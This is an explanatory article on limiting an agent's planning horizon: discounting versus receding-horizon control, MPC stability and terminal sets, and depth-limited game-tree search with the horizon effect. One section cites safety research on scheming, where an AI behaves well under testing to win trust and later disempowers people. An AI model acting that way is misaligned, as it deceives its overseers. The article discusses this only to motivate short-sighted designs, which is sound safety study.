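# Receding-horizon planning and search-depth limits as alternatives to discounting

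## Two ways to limit how much the future counts

In receding-horizon planning, an agent simulates a fixed number of steps into the future, finds the sequence of actions that scores best within that window, takes the first action, and then plans again from its new position. Engineers use this method to run chemical plants and steer vehicles, and game-playing programs do something similar when they search a few moves ahead. The window limits how much of the future can affect a decision. Discounting, the more common way to do this in artificial intelligence, counts every future reward but gives later rewards less weight. Both methods can make an agent short-sighted, and both give the designer a single number to adjust. But they can produce quite different behaviour, which matters to people who want an agent to be short-sighted for safety.

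### The parts of a decision problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents learn from reward. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is always in some *state*, which consists of its position, its battery charge, and the rooms that are still dirty. It has a few *actions*, such as driving forward, turning, or returning to its charging dock. At each time step it receives a *reward*, a number that might be 1 if it picks up a patch of dirt and 0 otherwise. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state.

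A simple robot needs only that. A robot that plans also has a *world model*, the part of the planner that predicts the results of an action (for example, driving forward from the kitchen door leads to the hall and uses a little charge). It may also have a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward obtainable from a given state.

Reward and value often differ. A robot sitting on its dock with a full battery gets a reward of 0, and so does a robot stuck under the sofa with 2% charge. But the first can still clean the whole flat, so its state has a much higher value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, makes the same distinction between immediate and long-run performance, and adds that an effective agent chooses by value. It treats the world model as optional, since some methods find a good policy by trial and error without one.

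If the robot has no end date, however, its total future reward can grow without limit, and two policies whose rewards both add up to infinity are hard to rank. Someone therefore has to decide how later rewards count toward the total.

### Shrinking weights and a hard stop

Write r₀ for the reward of the coming step, r₁ for the one after it, and so on. The discounted sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

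where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away gets multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight and a reward fifty steps away about half a percent. The weight gets very small but never reaches zero.

If every step gives a reward of 1, the total discounted reward is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter under a given discount factor. It is only a rough guide because, with γ = 0.9, about a third of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an effective horizon more exactly, relative to a chosen tolerance.

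*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) interprets γ in several ways. It can act as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. For example, a robot with a 10% chance of breaking permanently after each step has γ = 0.9 and lasts ten steps on average, which matches the effective horizon. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore think mathematical convenience explains much of the attention that discounting has received.

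Discounting makes the math easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when rewards have an upper and lower limit and the discount factor γ is below 1, the total discounted reward stays finite and the Bellman operator is a contraction. The Bellman operator updates each state's value to the best available sum of immediate reward and γ times the value of what comes next. Because it is a contraction, each update multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so the estimates converge from any first guess.

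The alternative is a *cutoff*:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1)

Here the first H rewards count fully and later rewards don't count. If a planner simulates exactly H steps, H is its *planning horizon*, also called depth in tree search. Within those H steps, a reward's timing doesn't affect its weight, so a patch of dirt picked up on the last step counts as much as one picked up on the first.

A cutoff sum is finite even without a discount factor γ. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers sometimes prefer this sum for tasks with a known endpoint or duration because it avoids discounting's systematic bias towards early rewards.

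The two rules coincide when γ = 0 or H = 1, because only the immediate reward then counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, describes this case as a greedy policy. At other settings, the rules can lead to different choices. In an example from Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, the first of three routes gives a reward of 2 per step after two steps without reward, the second gives 10 per step after five, and the third gives 11 per step after six.

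| Rule | First route | Second route | Third route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, H = 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Cutoff, H = 10 | 16 | 50 | 44 |

With a window of five steps, the first route is best because the other two yield no reward within the window. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the second is best. But γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of ten steps, twice the length of that window, which puts the cutoff at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. Widening the window to ten steps (the last row, which is not in the survey) makes the second route best under both rules, so some of the disagreement comes from the settings and not from the kind of rule. Kaelbling and colleagues note that lowering γ to 0.2 makes the first route best under discounting as well.

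### An end that moves and an end that stays put

A cutoff needs one more detail before it defines an agent: where does the window go once the agent has taken a step?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define both limits in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Under a *moving horizon* (they call it a constant horizon), an agent at step k counts a reward at step t fully if t − k is less than H, and otherwise not at all. Under a *fixed lifetime*, a reward at step t counts if t is less than a set number m, whatever the present step.

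With a moving horizon of 20 steps, the vacuum cleaner counts rewards through step 119 when it is at step 100, and through step 120 when it is at step 101. A second robot with a fixed lifetime that ends after step 119 counts the same rewards at step 100. By step 117, however, it has only three steps left, so driving back to the dock is pointless because there is no time to use the charge. Its best action in a given state therefore depends on the time step, whereas the robot with the moving horizon follows the same policy throughout.

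Kaelbling and colleagues describe both robots with a single "finite-horizon model". The fixed-lifetime robot takes the best action for h remaining steps, then the best for h − 1, and so on down to one. The other robot always takes the best action for h remaining steps, which is called receding-horizon control.

Because the two share a name, it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other where it doesn't hold. A scheme that takes thirty steps to produce a reward is worthless to an agent whose rewards stop counting after twenty. An agent with a moving horizon of twenty steps may well still be running when the reward arrives, and by then the reward will be inside its window. A moving horizon can also lead an agent to keep revising its own plans, as Lattimore and Hutter show, while a fixed lifetime or a constant discount factor does not.

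### Objective, lookahead and running time

"Short horizon" can refer to how far ahead the objective counts outcomes, how far ahead the planner simulates, or how long the agent keeps running.

A chess program's objective is to win, which may take sixty moves, while its search might cover eight. The program itself may run on a server for months, playing one game after another. Each of these lengths can change without affecting the other two. For example, shutting the program down after an hour doesn't change its search depth, and reducing the search depth doesn't change its objective.

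A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards in the objective, while a planning horizon limits how far ahead the planner simulates. The horizon also limits the objective only if the score includes nothing from beyond it, and that is often not so. Chess programs, for example, usually score the last position they simulate by how promising it looks, and that score is partly a forecast of the moves the search left out.

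How long an agent runs is separate from how far ahead it plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent that plans only N steps ahead but acts for an unlimited number of steps.

Textbook terms do not always distinguish how long a task lasts from how far ahead an agent simulates. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on how agents differ, defines the planning horizon as how far an agent looks into the future when deciding what to do. A doctor with time for one test before treating a patient has two stages to plan for. A robot travelling to a location looks ahead until it arrives, without knowing in advance how many steps that will take. The section then describes an "infinite horizon planner" as one that plans on going on forever, such as the module that keeps a legged robot upright. But a balance module could do its job for years while simulating only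 the next second or so, so "infinite" fits the duration of its task better than the length of its simulation. The same passage usefully points out that one delivery robot can have a balance module that never finishes, an errand that ends when the coffee arrives, and a schedule that covers a fixed number of hours.

With a trained neural network, even how far into the future the objective extends can be hard to establish, because nobody wrote the objective into the network. Engineers usually divide training into episodes, but what they call an episode can differ from the period over which training actually pushes the model to optimise. Carlsmith (2023) calls this period the "incentivized episode" in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training. Finding out whether the two differ requires a detailed look at how the training signal flows.

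Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues observe that agents trained only on immediate reward can still learn policies that work over longer periods. They compare these agents to language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) but still write coherent paragraphs.

### Why safety researchers want short-sighted agents

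The behaviours that worry safety researchers most tend to reduce an agent's reward now and increase it later. An agent that gathers money or influence gives up immediate reward for means it can use afterwards, and one that behaves well under testing to win trust benefits only once the testing has stopped. If the objective does not extend that far, it includes the lost reward but not the later gain. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a "myopic" agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question put to it, and suggests that such an agent might lack instrumental incentives, meaning reasons to acquire things because they help with some other goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes a long-horizon goal in its definition of deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues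 a goal its developers do not share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Carlsmith likewise treats goals that extend beyond the training episode as a precondition for scheming, and thinks that training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk.

How much short-sightedness reduces the risk of power-seeking depends partly on how likely that risk was in the first place, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the standard argument that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. Short-sightedness can also make agents less useful for long-term tasks. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) expects demand for agents that are not myopic, since people have long-term objectives and will probably want help with tasks such as running factories. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning,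 holds that a longer or shorter planning horizon is neither good nor bad in itself. It mentions recommendation systems that use a longer horizon to account for whether content providers stay on the platform, and it asks designers to document their choice of horizon and its risks.

### Work or build

A small example is enough to compare the two methods. An agent has two options.

- **Work** pays 1 every step.
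- **Build** pays 0 for nine steps and then 5 every step for ever.

Both streams of reward are deterministic, and the agent's world model predicts them correctly. Build could stand for putting up a factory, learning a trade, or slowly accumulating power in a way that a safety researcher would like to rule out. The arithmetic is the same in each case, so a limit that blocks the dangerous version also blocks the useful ones.

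If the agent's planner simulates only five steps (H = 5), it predicts five rewards of 0 for Build and five rewards of 1 for Work. The simulation ends before any sign that the zeros stop. This does not settle whether the agent will ever build, or whether rewards after step H can still influence its choices.

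## Planning a few steps, acting once and planning again

Control engineers call receding-horizon planning *model predictive control*, or MPC. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) traces it to a 1963 paper by Propoĭ, though computers were then too slow for the idea to have much impact. Chemical plants began using it successfully in the 1970s because their processes change slowly enough for a computer to find a plan between actions.

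### The control loop

Suppose a controller has to hold a chemical reactor at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling valve once a minute, with a planning horizon of H = 20. It repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state (say the reactor is at 83 °C).
2. Use the world model to find the 20 valve settings with the best predicted result over the next 20 minutes.
3. Apply the first setting.
4. Discard the other 19, wait for the next minute, and return to step 1.

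The window advances by a minute on each pass, so this is a moving horizon.

Engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed. Write x₀ for the measured state, u₀, u₁ and so on for the planned actions, and x₁, x₂ and so on for the states the model predicts. In Grüne's formulation (with H for the horizon), the second step of the loop solves this problem:

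minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_(H−1), u_(H−1)) + F(x_H)

subject to x_(j+1) = f(x_j, u_j), with every u_j in U, every x_j in X, and x_H in T.

- f is the world model.
- ℓ is the cost of one step, such as the squared distance from 80 °C plus a charge for moving the valve.
- U and X are the permitted actions and states.
- F is the *terminal cost*, a score for the state in which the plan ends. People who work on tree search call it a leaf value.
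- T is the *terminal set*, a condition that the last planned state must meet.

If F is zero and T allows every permitted state, what remains is the plain cutoff.

Limits on actions and limits on states differ in practice, as Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017) explain in the textbook *Model Predictive Control*. A valve can't open further than fully open, whatever the controller commands. A maximum temperature is a limit the operators want to keep, and a disturbance can make that impossible. Engineers therefore often let the plan exceed a state limit at a penalty, so that the search always returns some plan.

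Replanning also limits the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose the real reactor gains 0.1 °C more each minute than the model predicts. If the controller applied all 20 settings without measuring again, the error could build up to about 2 °C. With a new measurement every minute, only 0.1 °C builds up before the next plan takes it into account. The model still makes the same error in every plan, so the reactor may settle slightly off target. Grüne's guarantees assume a mismatch small enough to ignore. Larger mismatches need *robust* MPC, a family of methods that plan for a range of possible errors.

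### How a short window can cause instability

A new measurement gives the controller the system's current state but no information about what will happen after step H, and this can be enough to make a system fail. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) notes that replacing one unlimited planning problem with a series of short ones can make the system unstable. Here, a system is stable if it converges to its target and stays close to it whenever it starts close.

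For example, let x be the deviation from the target, and suppose it doubles every step without intervention, roughly as a pole tips over faster the further it leans. An action u changes the next deviation to 2x + u. The penalty at each step is x² + u², the squared deviation plus the squared effort.

With H = 1, the plan's cost contains the present deviation, which no action can change, and the effort. The cheapest action is therefore to do nothing. The controller replans at every step, reaches the same answer each time, and the deviation keeps doubling. With H = 2, the cost also includes the deviation one step later, so some effort pays off. The best action is then u = −x, which holds the deviation where it is. Longer windows do better:

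| Planning horizon H | Deviation after each step, as a multiple of the last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.38 |

These controllers all have the same model and cost per step, and they all replan constantly. A longer window always helps here, but not in general. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) points to numerical examples in which lengthening the window makes a system unstable. The overview also notes that MPC started out in industry without theoretical guarantees.

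### A car that has to stop before a wall

A short window can also lead a system into a state with no acceptable plan. For example, suppose a car is moving at 5 cells per step, with 12 free cells between it and a wall. Before each step, the planner either keeps the speed or cuts it by 1, and the car then moves that many cells. The planner looks two steps ahead, scores plans by the distance covered, and rejects any that hit the wall within those two steps.

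At the start, the fastest plan is for the car to hold its speed for two steps, which takes 10 of the 12 cells. The car moves 5 cells and has 7 left. Now the only two-step plan that avoids the wall is to slow down twice, covering 4 + 3 = 7 cells. The car slows to 4 and has 3 cells left, and every two-step plan now ends in the wall. It brakes as hard as it can, uses up the last 3 cells, and crashes at a speed of 2.

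The planner's predictions were correct at every step, but its first choice made the crash unavoidable. When it made that choice, the crash was still beyond its planning horizon.

Now add a terminal set: the car must still be able to stop from the last planned state. A car at speed v needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop, which is 10 cells at speed 5, 6 at speed 4 and 3 at speed 3. The planner has four plans to check at the start:

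| Plan | Speed at the end | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Keep, slow | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Slow, keep | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Slow, slow | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Only the last plan qualifies, so the car brakes at once. If the planner continues this way, the car moves 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 cells in successive steps and stops in the last free cell. It keeps its speed once, when there is room.

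A longer window would also prevent the crash. With four steps, the planner would reject any plan that begins at full speed, because the car would cover at least 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14 cells and hit the wall. The terminal set gets the same result with a window of two, because the formula v(v − 1)/2 accounts for the rest of the braking. Simulating two steps without it would have led to the wrong decision, so an inspector who knew only that H = 2 would underestimate how much of the future this planner takes into account.

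### What terminal conditions guarantee

The first car reached a state with no acceptable plan, so its planning problem lacked what control theorists call *recursive feasibility*. A planning problem has this property if, whenever it has a solution, it will still have one after the controller carries out the first action. A simple way to ensure this, given by Grüne, is to choose a terminal set that the system can always stay inside. The braking condition meets this requirement because a car that can stop can brake for one step and still be able to stop.

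The proof reuses the old plan. After the first action, H − 1 planned actions remain, and they lead to a state in T. Some action keeps the system in T for one more step. Adding that action to the end gives a new plan of H actions that satisfies every constraint. So if the model is right, the planner always has at least one valid plan, though it may find a better one.

Stability needs a condition on the terminal cost too. From every state x in T, there must be an action u that keeps the system in T and satisfies

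F(f(x, u)) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, u).

The terminal cost must fall by at least the cost of the step. Compared with the old plan, the extended plan leaves out the cost of the step just taken and adds a step at the end, but the fall in F offsets the cost of that added step. The best predicted cost therefore drops at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken, and since costs can't go below zero, the drops must shrink towards zero. If ℓ is zero only at the target and grows with distance from it, the system must converge to the target. Grüne says that *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) probably gave the first systematic account of these conditions, and describes its framework as the standard one.

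In the doubling example, F(x) = 5x² meets the condition. With this terminal cost, even the controller with H = 1 cuts the deviation to a third at every step, whereas without a terminal cost it let the deviation double. Roboticists have also tried learning a terminal cost from data, partly because a window that is too short leads to myopic decisions, as Hatch and Boots (2021) note in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*.

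These guarantees require working out F and T in advance. That takes one line of algebra for a car on a grid, but Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, describe it as often challenging and add that simplifying assumptions can make the controller overly conservative. A terminal set also rules out starting states from which the system can't reach T within the window. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) notes that covering a large region typically takes a long horizon, and leaves out terminal conditions partly for this reason.

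### Stability from a long enough window

Without terminal conditions, the best predicted cost may fall by less than the full cost of each step. Grüne shows that the system still converges if the best predicted cost falls at every step by at least a fraction α of that step's cost, with α above zero.

To find α, let γ_K be a number such that the best plan of K steps never costs more than γ_K times the cheapest possible single step from the same state. (These numbers have nothing to do with the discount factor γ.) Then

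α = 1 − (γ_H − 1)·B / (A − B),

where A is the product γ₂·γ₃·…·γ_H and B is the product (γ₂ − 1)·(γ₃ − 1)·…·(γ_H − 1). If the γ_K stay below some fixed limit as K grows, α approaches 1, so a long enough window always stabilises the system. The total cost of running the controller for ever is then at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost.

For the doubling example, γ₂ is 3, γ₃ is 4, γ₄ is 4.2, and later values level off near 4.24. The formula gives α = −2 for H = 3 and α ≈ −0.3 for H = 5, and a negative α guarantees nothing. α first turns positive at H = 6, where it is about 0.08, but the system is already stable at H = 3. At H = 6, the formula guarantees only that the controller's cost is at most about 13 times the lowest possible, while its actual cost is almost exactly the lowest possible. *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost* (2021) likewise describes such bounds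 as often too conservative for practical use.

Safety limits make planning harder. Without a terminal set, the simplest way to ensure recursive feasibility is to assume that the system can stay within X from every state in X. The car violates this assumption, because at speed 4 with 3 free cells ahead it hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid crashing. Grüne describes the assumption as very difficult to check in general. Another approach is to assume only that the system can stay safe within some region around the target, and to use a long window to reach that region. Perez and colleagues report that some results of this kind require very long windows.

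Their own remedy is to simulate a tail of extra steps after the main window and multiply the tail's costs by a weight of at least 1/α. The weighted tail acts as a terminal cost, so nobody has to design F or T by hand. Raising the weight enlarges the region in which they can prove stability, until it includes every state from which the system can get close to the target within the main window. The tail must still be long enough for α to be positive, so the method replaces part of the design work with extra lookahead.

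All of these stability results assume that the cost of a step measures distance from a target, so an action that soon brings the system closer also soon lowers the cost. The Build option from the earlier example produces no such early improvement during its nine steps without reward, so these theorems give no reason to expect a five-step planner to choose it.

### Measurements of horizon length

Theory suggests that longer windows usually help if the model is accurate and the planner finds the best plan. *HaM-World* (2026) tests different window lengths with a learned world model, which is less accurate the further ahead it predicts. The planner controls simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object. It draws 128 candidate action sequences, keeps the 16 best, draws new ones close to those, and repeats this for six rounds. Its normal horizon is 6. The researchers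 took models trained for 100,000 steps and changed only the horizon.

| Task | Return at H = 6 | Best return (and its H) | Return at H = 20 | Change from H = 6 to H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | −16.3% |

The horizon that gave the highest return (the total reward in one run of the task) was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, return was lower than at the normal setting on three of the four tasks, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

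The paper attributes the losses to prediction errors that compound along the simulated path. On the finger task, the squared prediction error rose from 0.72 after 3 steps to 11.55 after 20. The planner starts again from a real observation at every step, so it needs an accurate forecast of step 20 only if its window extends that far. Prediction error may not fully explain the losses, because on cartpole the error grew more than ninefold over the same range and the return still rose slightly. The search may also have become worse, since a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a 6-step plan and the number of candidates stayed the same.

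The planner adds a learned estimate of later reward to the end of each plan, so rewards beyond the window affect its choices even at H = 6. The result therefore doesn't show that these tasks need only 6 to 14 steps of foresight.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) compared horizons using an exact simulator instead of a learned model. Their paper, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes a *shield*, a program that checks each action proposed by a neural network before the agent carries it out. The shield simulates a simple backup policy, such as braking hard, to test whether it could still bring the agent to a safe halt after that action. If not, a planner searches for a better plan. Every state in that plan has to pass the same test, so the braking car's condition applies throughout the window and not just at the end. If the planner finds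 no such plan, the backup policy takes over.

Banerjee and colleagues trained agents with horizons of 1, 5 and 9 to reach a goal inside two thick, rotating circular walls, each with one small opening. The agent with H = 1 did far worse than the one with H = 5, earning less reward and triggering the shield more often. The agent with H = 9 learned faster than the one with H = 5, but both ended at the same level. This planner, too, adds a learned estimate of later reward at the end of its window, which Banerjee and colleagues credit with keeping short plans from being myopic. As training improves that estimate, simulating four more steps helps less.

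The safety guarantee rests on the halting test and the backup policy, not on the horizon, and holds even at H = 1. The horizon affected how well the agent did its task and how much computation each plan took. When Banerjee and colleagues raised it from 2 to 9, the computation needed to explore the search tree to its full depth grew roughly exponentially.

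## Searching a tree of possible futures to a fixed depth

Unlike a valve controller, which can choose any setting between closed and open, a game-playing program has a short list of legal moves, so it can simulate each of them, then every possible reply, and so on. The simulated futures form a tree whose *root* is the present state and whose *leaves* are the states where the simulation stops.

### A small tree

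Suppose a program has three moves, and each of them can lead to two further states. A search to depth 2 takes four steps:

1. Expand the tree by simulating all three moves and both continuations of each, which gives six leaves.
2. Score each leaf by how good the state looks.
3. Back the scores up, which means combining each pair of leaf scores into one score for the move above them.
4. Play the move with the highest score.

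The third step depends on who or what decides between the two continuations. If the program decides, it will pick the better one, so the move gets the higher score. If an opponent decides, the move gets the lower score. If a coin toss decides, the move gets the average of the two scores.

| Move | Leaf scores | Program decides (maximum) | Opponent decides (minimum) | Coin decides (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
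| Left | 8 and 0 | **8** | 0 | 4 |
| Middle | 7 and 3 | 7 | 3 | **5** |
| Right | 5 and 4 | 5 | **4** | 4.5 |

The best move is different in each case, although the leaves are the same. In a deeper tree, the program repeats the third step level by level until it reaches the root. Chess programs alternate between maximum and minimum, which is why this search is called *minimax*. If actions earn rewards along the way, the program adds them to the leaf's score.

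A depth limit takes very little code. The lecture notes for UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) describe it as a number that the program passes to the search, lowers by one at each level, and checks for zero.

### What each extra step costs

With b moves in every state, a search tree of depth d has b^d leaves. Chess positions often have around 30 legal moves, which gives 810,000 leaves at depth 4 and about 656 billion at depth 8. According to an estimate in the documentation of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, a plain minimax search would not get past a depth of 8 or maybe 10, even at millions of positions per second.

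Some of this work is unnecessary. Suppose an opponent decides the second step in the table, and the program has already found that Right is worth 4. Once it finds the 3 under Middle, it can skip Middle's other leaf, because the opponent can limit Middle's value to 3 or less. This is called *alpha–beta pruning*. It never makes the result worse, and at best it roughly doubles the depth a program can reach with the same amount of computation.

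Different sequences of actions also often lead to the same state. A robot that can step in four directions on an open floor has about a million sequences of ten steps, but they all end in one of 121 cells. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, describe a method that first lists the states the agent can reach within h steps and then works backwards through them, so the amount of computation grows with the number of those states rather than the number of sequences.

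Randomness makes exhaustive search take much more computation, because a plan must specify an action for every state that might come up. With A actions, S states and a depth of h, Efroni and colleagues put the computation needed to compare all such plans at A^(S·h), against A^h when nothing is random. *Sparse sampling* draws a few outcomes at random for each action instead of listing them all. With 2 actions, 5 draws per action and a depth of 3, the tree has (2 × 5)³ = 1,000 leaves, even if each action could lead to a million different states. The computation still grows exponentially with depth.

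### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one state at a time and spends most of its effort on actions that have done well so far, instead of trying to cover every branch. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes a loop of three steps. The program walks down the tree from the root until it reaches a state it hasn't visited before. It scores that state and adds it to the tree. Then it updates the average score of every state it passed on the way. When the simulation budget runs out, the program plays the root action with the best average.

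The most widely used version, UCT, decides where to walk by choosing the action with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average score so far, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the current state, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. (At an opponent's turn, the scores change sign.) Suppose c = 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a state. One action has an average of 0.6 after 80 tries, and another has 0.5 after 20. The formula gives 0.84 for the first and 0.98 for the second, so the next simulation tries the second, because the search knows less about it.

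This search has a simulation budget but no single depth. In a game with ten moves per position, a budget of 1,000 simulations would produce a tree about three moves deep if the search spread them evenly, but the tree could follow one line of play for dozens of moves if that line kept looking best. Each simulation adds at most one state, so the budget does limit the depth to 1,000 steps. That is far looser than any horizon a designer would pick to keep an agent short-sighted, so a designer who wants a short horizon has to add a separate depth limit.

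Even then, the scores could depend on moves beyond the tree. Originally, programs scored a new state with a random *playout*, playing random moves from there to the end of the game. The scores in a tree three moves deep can therefore come from the results of complete games. Other programs score new states with a hand-written formula or, like AlphaZero, a trained neural network.

### Nominal and actual depth

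Minimax programs have a stated depth, but they often search beyond it. Chess programmers count depth in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one player. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In three minutes, the machine could search every line of play to an average of 12.2 plies. But its designers wanted a very uneven search, because strong human players calculate forcing lines much further than any uniform search could reach.

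Deep Blue gave a line of play credit for forcing moves, such as a move that was much better than every alternative or the only legal way out of check. When one side had collected enough credit, the program used it to search extra plies along that line. In the published code, the counter that falls by one at each level can therefore also go up. At the end of the line, a *quiescence search* continued with captures and certain checks until the position was calm enough to score.

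Campbell and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller version of the machine. These are the results for a position that did not look especially tactical:

| Nominal depth (plies) | Longest line, estimated (plies) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 11–21 |
| 8 | 16–26 |
| 10 | 25–35 |
| 12 | 30–40 |

The second column is an estimate because the team that built the machine couldn't directly measure how far its chess chips had searched, and relied on simulations of them.

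Modern engines search even less evenly. According to Stockfish's documentation, the program cuts off most branches before the stated depth and follows many others past it. At a depth of 50, it considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average. That makes about 640 million positions (1.5^50), compared with about 7 × 10^73 for a full search with 30 moves per ply. This pruning can make Stockfish miss a short checkmate that a plain search would have found at a much lower depth.

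The project's glossary, *General terms*, defines depth as a counter in the main search loop and says there is "no simple connection" between it and the depth actually searched. Engines also report a *selective depth*, which the glossary defines as the depth of the deepest principal variation, or line of best play. The forum thread *UCI seldepth?* quotes a sample of engine output with a depth of 2 and a selective depth of 7.

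Extensions like these could change the choice between Work and Build. Build earns nothing within a strict limit of five steps, so the planner would choose Work. If it followed the Build branch to step 12, a smaller extension than Deep Blue's, Build would earn 15 by then and Work would earn 12. The planner would then choose Build, although someone who had read "depth 5" in the settings would expect it to choose Work.

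### Choosing the depth state by state

Chess extensions follow rules that programmers wrote for chess. In *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022) look for a general way to decide which states to search more deeply.

In one example, a chain of n states has a reward only at the far end, and the agent's initial policy is to leave the chain from every state. The agent then improves its policy in rounds. With a lookahead of one step, each round corrects only one more state, because the value of the reward travels back one state at a time. With a lookahead of h steps, the value travels back h states per round, so the agent needs n/h rounds. But in each round the deeper search makes a difference only in a few states near the point the value has reached. If there are two actions, searching h steps from every state takes about n·2^h operations per round,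 while searching deeply only where it helps takes about n + 2^h. For a chain of 1,000 states and h = 10, that is about a million operations compared with about two thousand.

One algorithm from Rosenberg and colleagues ranks states by how far their current value is from the best achievable value, and searches deepest from those with the largest gap. The best achievable value isn't known until the problem is solved, so in practice the algorithm uses an estimate. For a 30-by-30 maze, they got that estimate by merging cells into blocks and solving the smaller maze. Even counting this extra work, the algorithm did as well as the best fixed depth between 1 and 7. On four Atari games, a neural-network version beat every fixed depth from 0 to 3 on two and matched the best of them on the other two. The main benefit is that nobody has to find the best fixed depth by trial and error.

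Search depth can also vary with time. Efroni and colleagues' planner stores value estimates only for every h-th time step and always looks ahead to the next stored one. With h = 3, it looks three steps ahead, then two, then one, then three again.

### The horizon effect

In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Berliner named the *horizon effect*, a kind of error that comes from stopping a search at a fixed depth and scoring whatever position it has reached. The best-known example is in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

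Suppose White has a bishop that Black's pawns are about to trap, and a chess program searches three plies ahead, then checks only captures. If the bishop retreats, Black advances a pawn and traps it, and the search correctly finds that White will lose the bishop. But White can first push a pawn that attacks a knight. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and the bishop's retreat is then the third ply. Black can still trap the bishop with the same pawn move, but the program doesn't consider it because it isn't a capture. The search therefore wrongly concludes that White can save the bishop by giving up a pawn.

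On the next turn the threat is still there, so the program looks for another diversion. Berliner expects it to give up a rook for a bishop. With the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop and 5 for a rook), White has given away 1 + 2 = 3 points and will still lose the bishop, for a total loss of 6 points instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from a clear lead to a hopeless position.

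Unlike the five-step planner in the Work and Build example, which leaves out a distant gain whatever it does in the meantime, the chess program can change when the loss happens. Its search therefore favors moves that push the loss just past the cutoff, as long as they give up less than the loss itself.

Berliner also describes a positive version, in which a program takes a gain too early. In one of his positions, White can advance a pawn at once and force Black to give up a knight for it. If White first prepares with two quiet bishop moves, the pawn becomes a queen and Black gets nothing in return. A program that searches only three plies finds just the smaller gain and takes it.

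Searching slightly deeper doesn't solve the problem. One program of the time checked its best line for another two plies, enough to expose the pawn push. But Berliner points out that this check catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and that a longer delay still hides the threat. He preferred to apply the same rules on both sides of the cutoff, so that a program can't hide a threat by moving it from one part of the search to the other. Deep Blue still had such a boundary between its software and its chess chips, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could cause horizon effects.

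### When deeper search plays worse

*HaM-World* reports that its planner did worse with long windows on most tasks and attributes this to prediction errors. A chess program has the exact rules, so its simulations are correct at any depth. Yet in the early 1980s researchers found artificial games in which minimax makes worse decisions the deeper it searches, an effect they called *lookahead pathology*.

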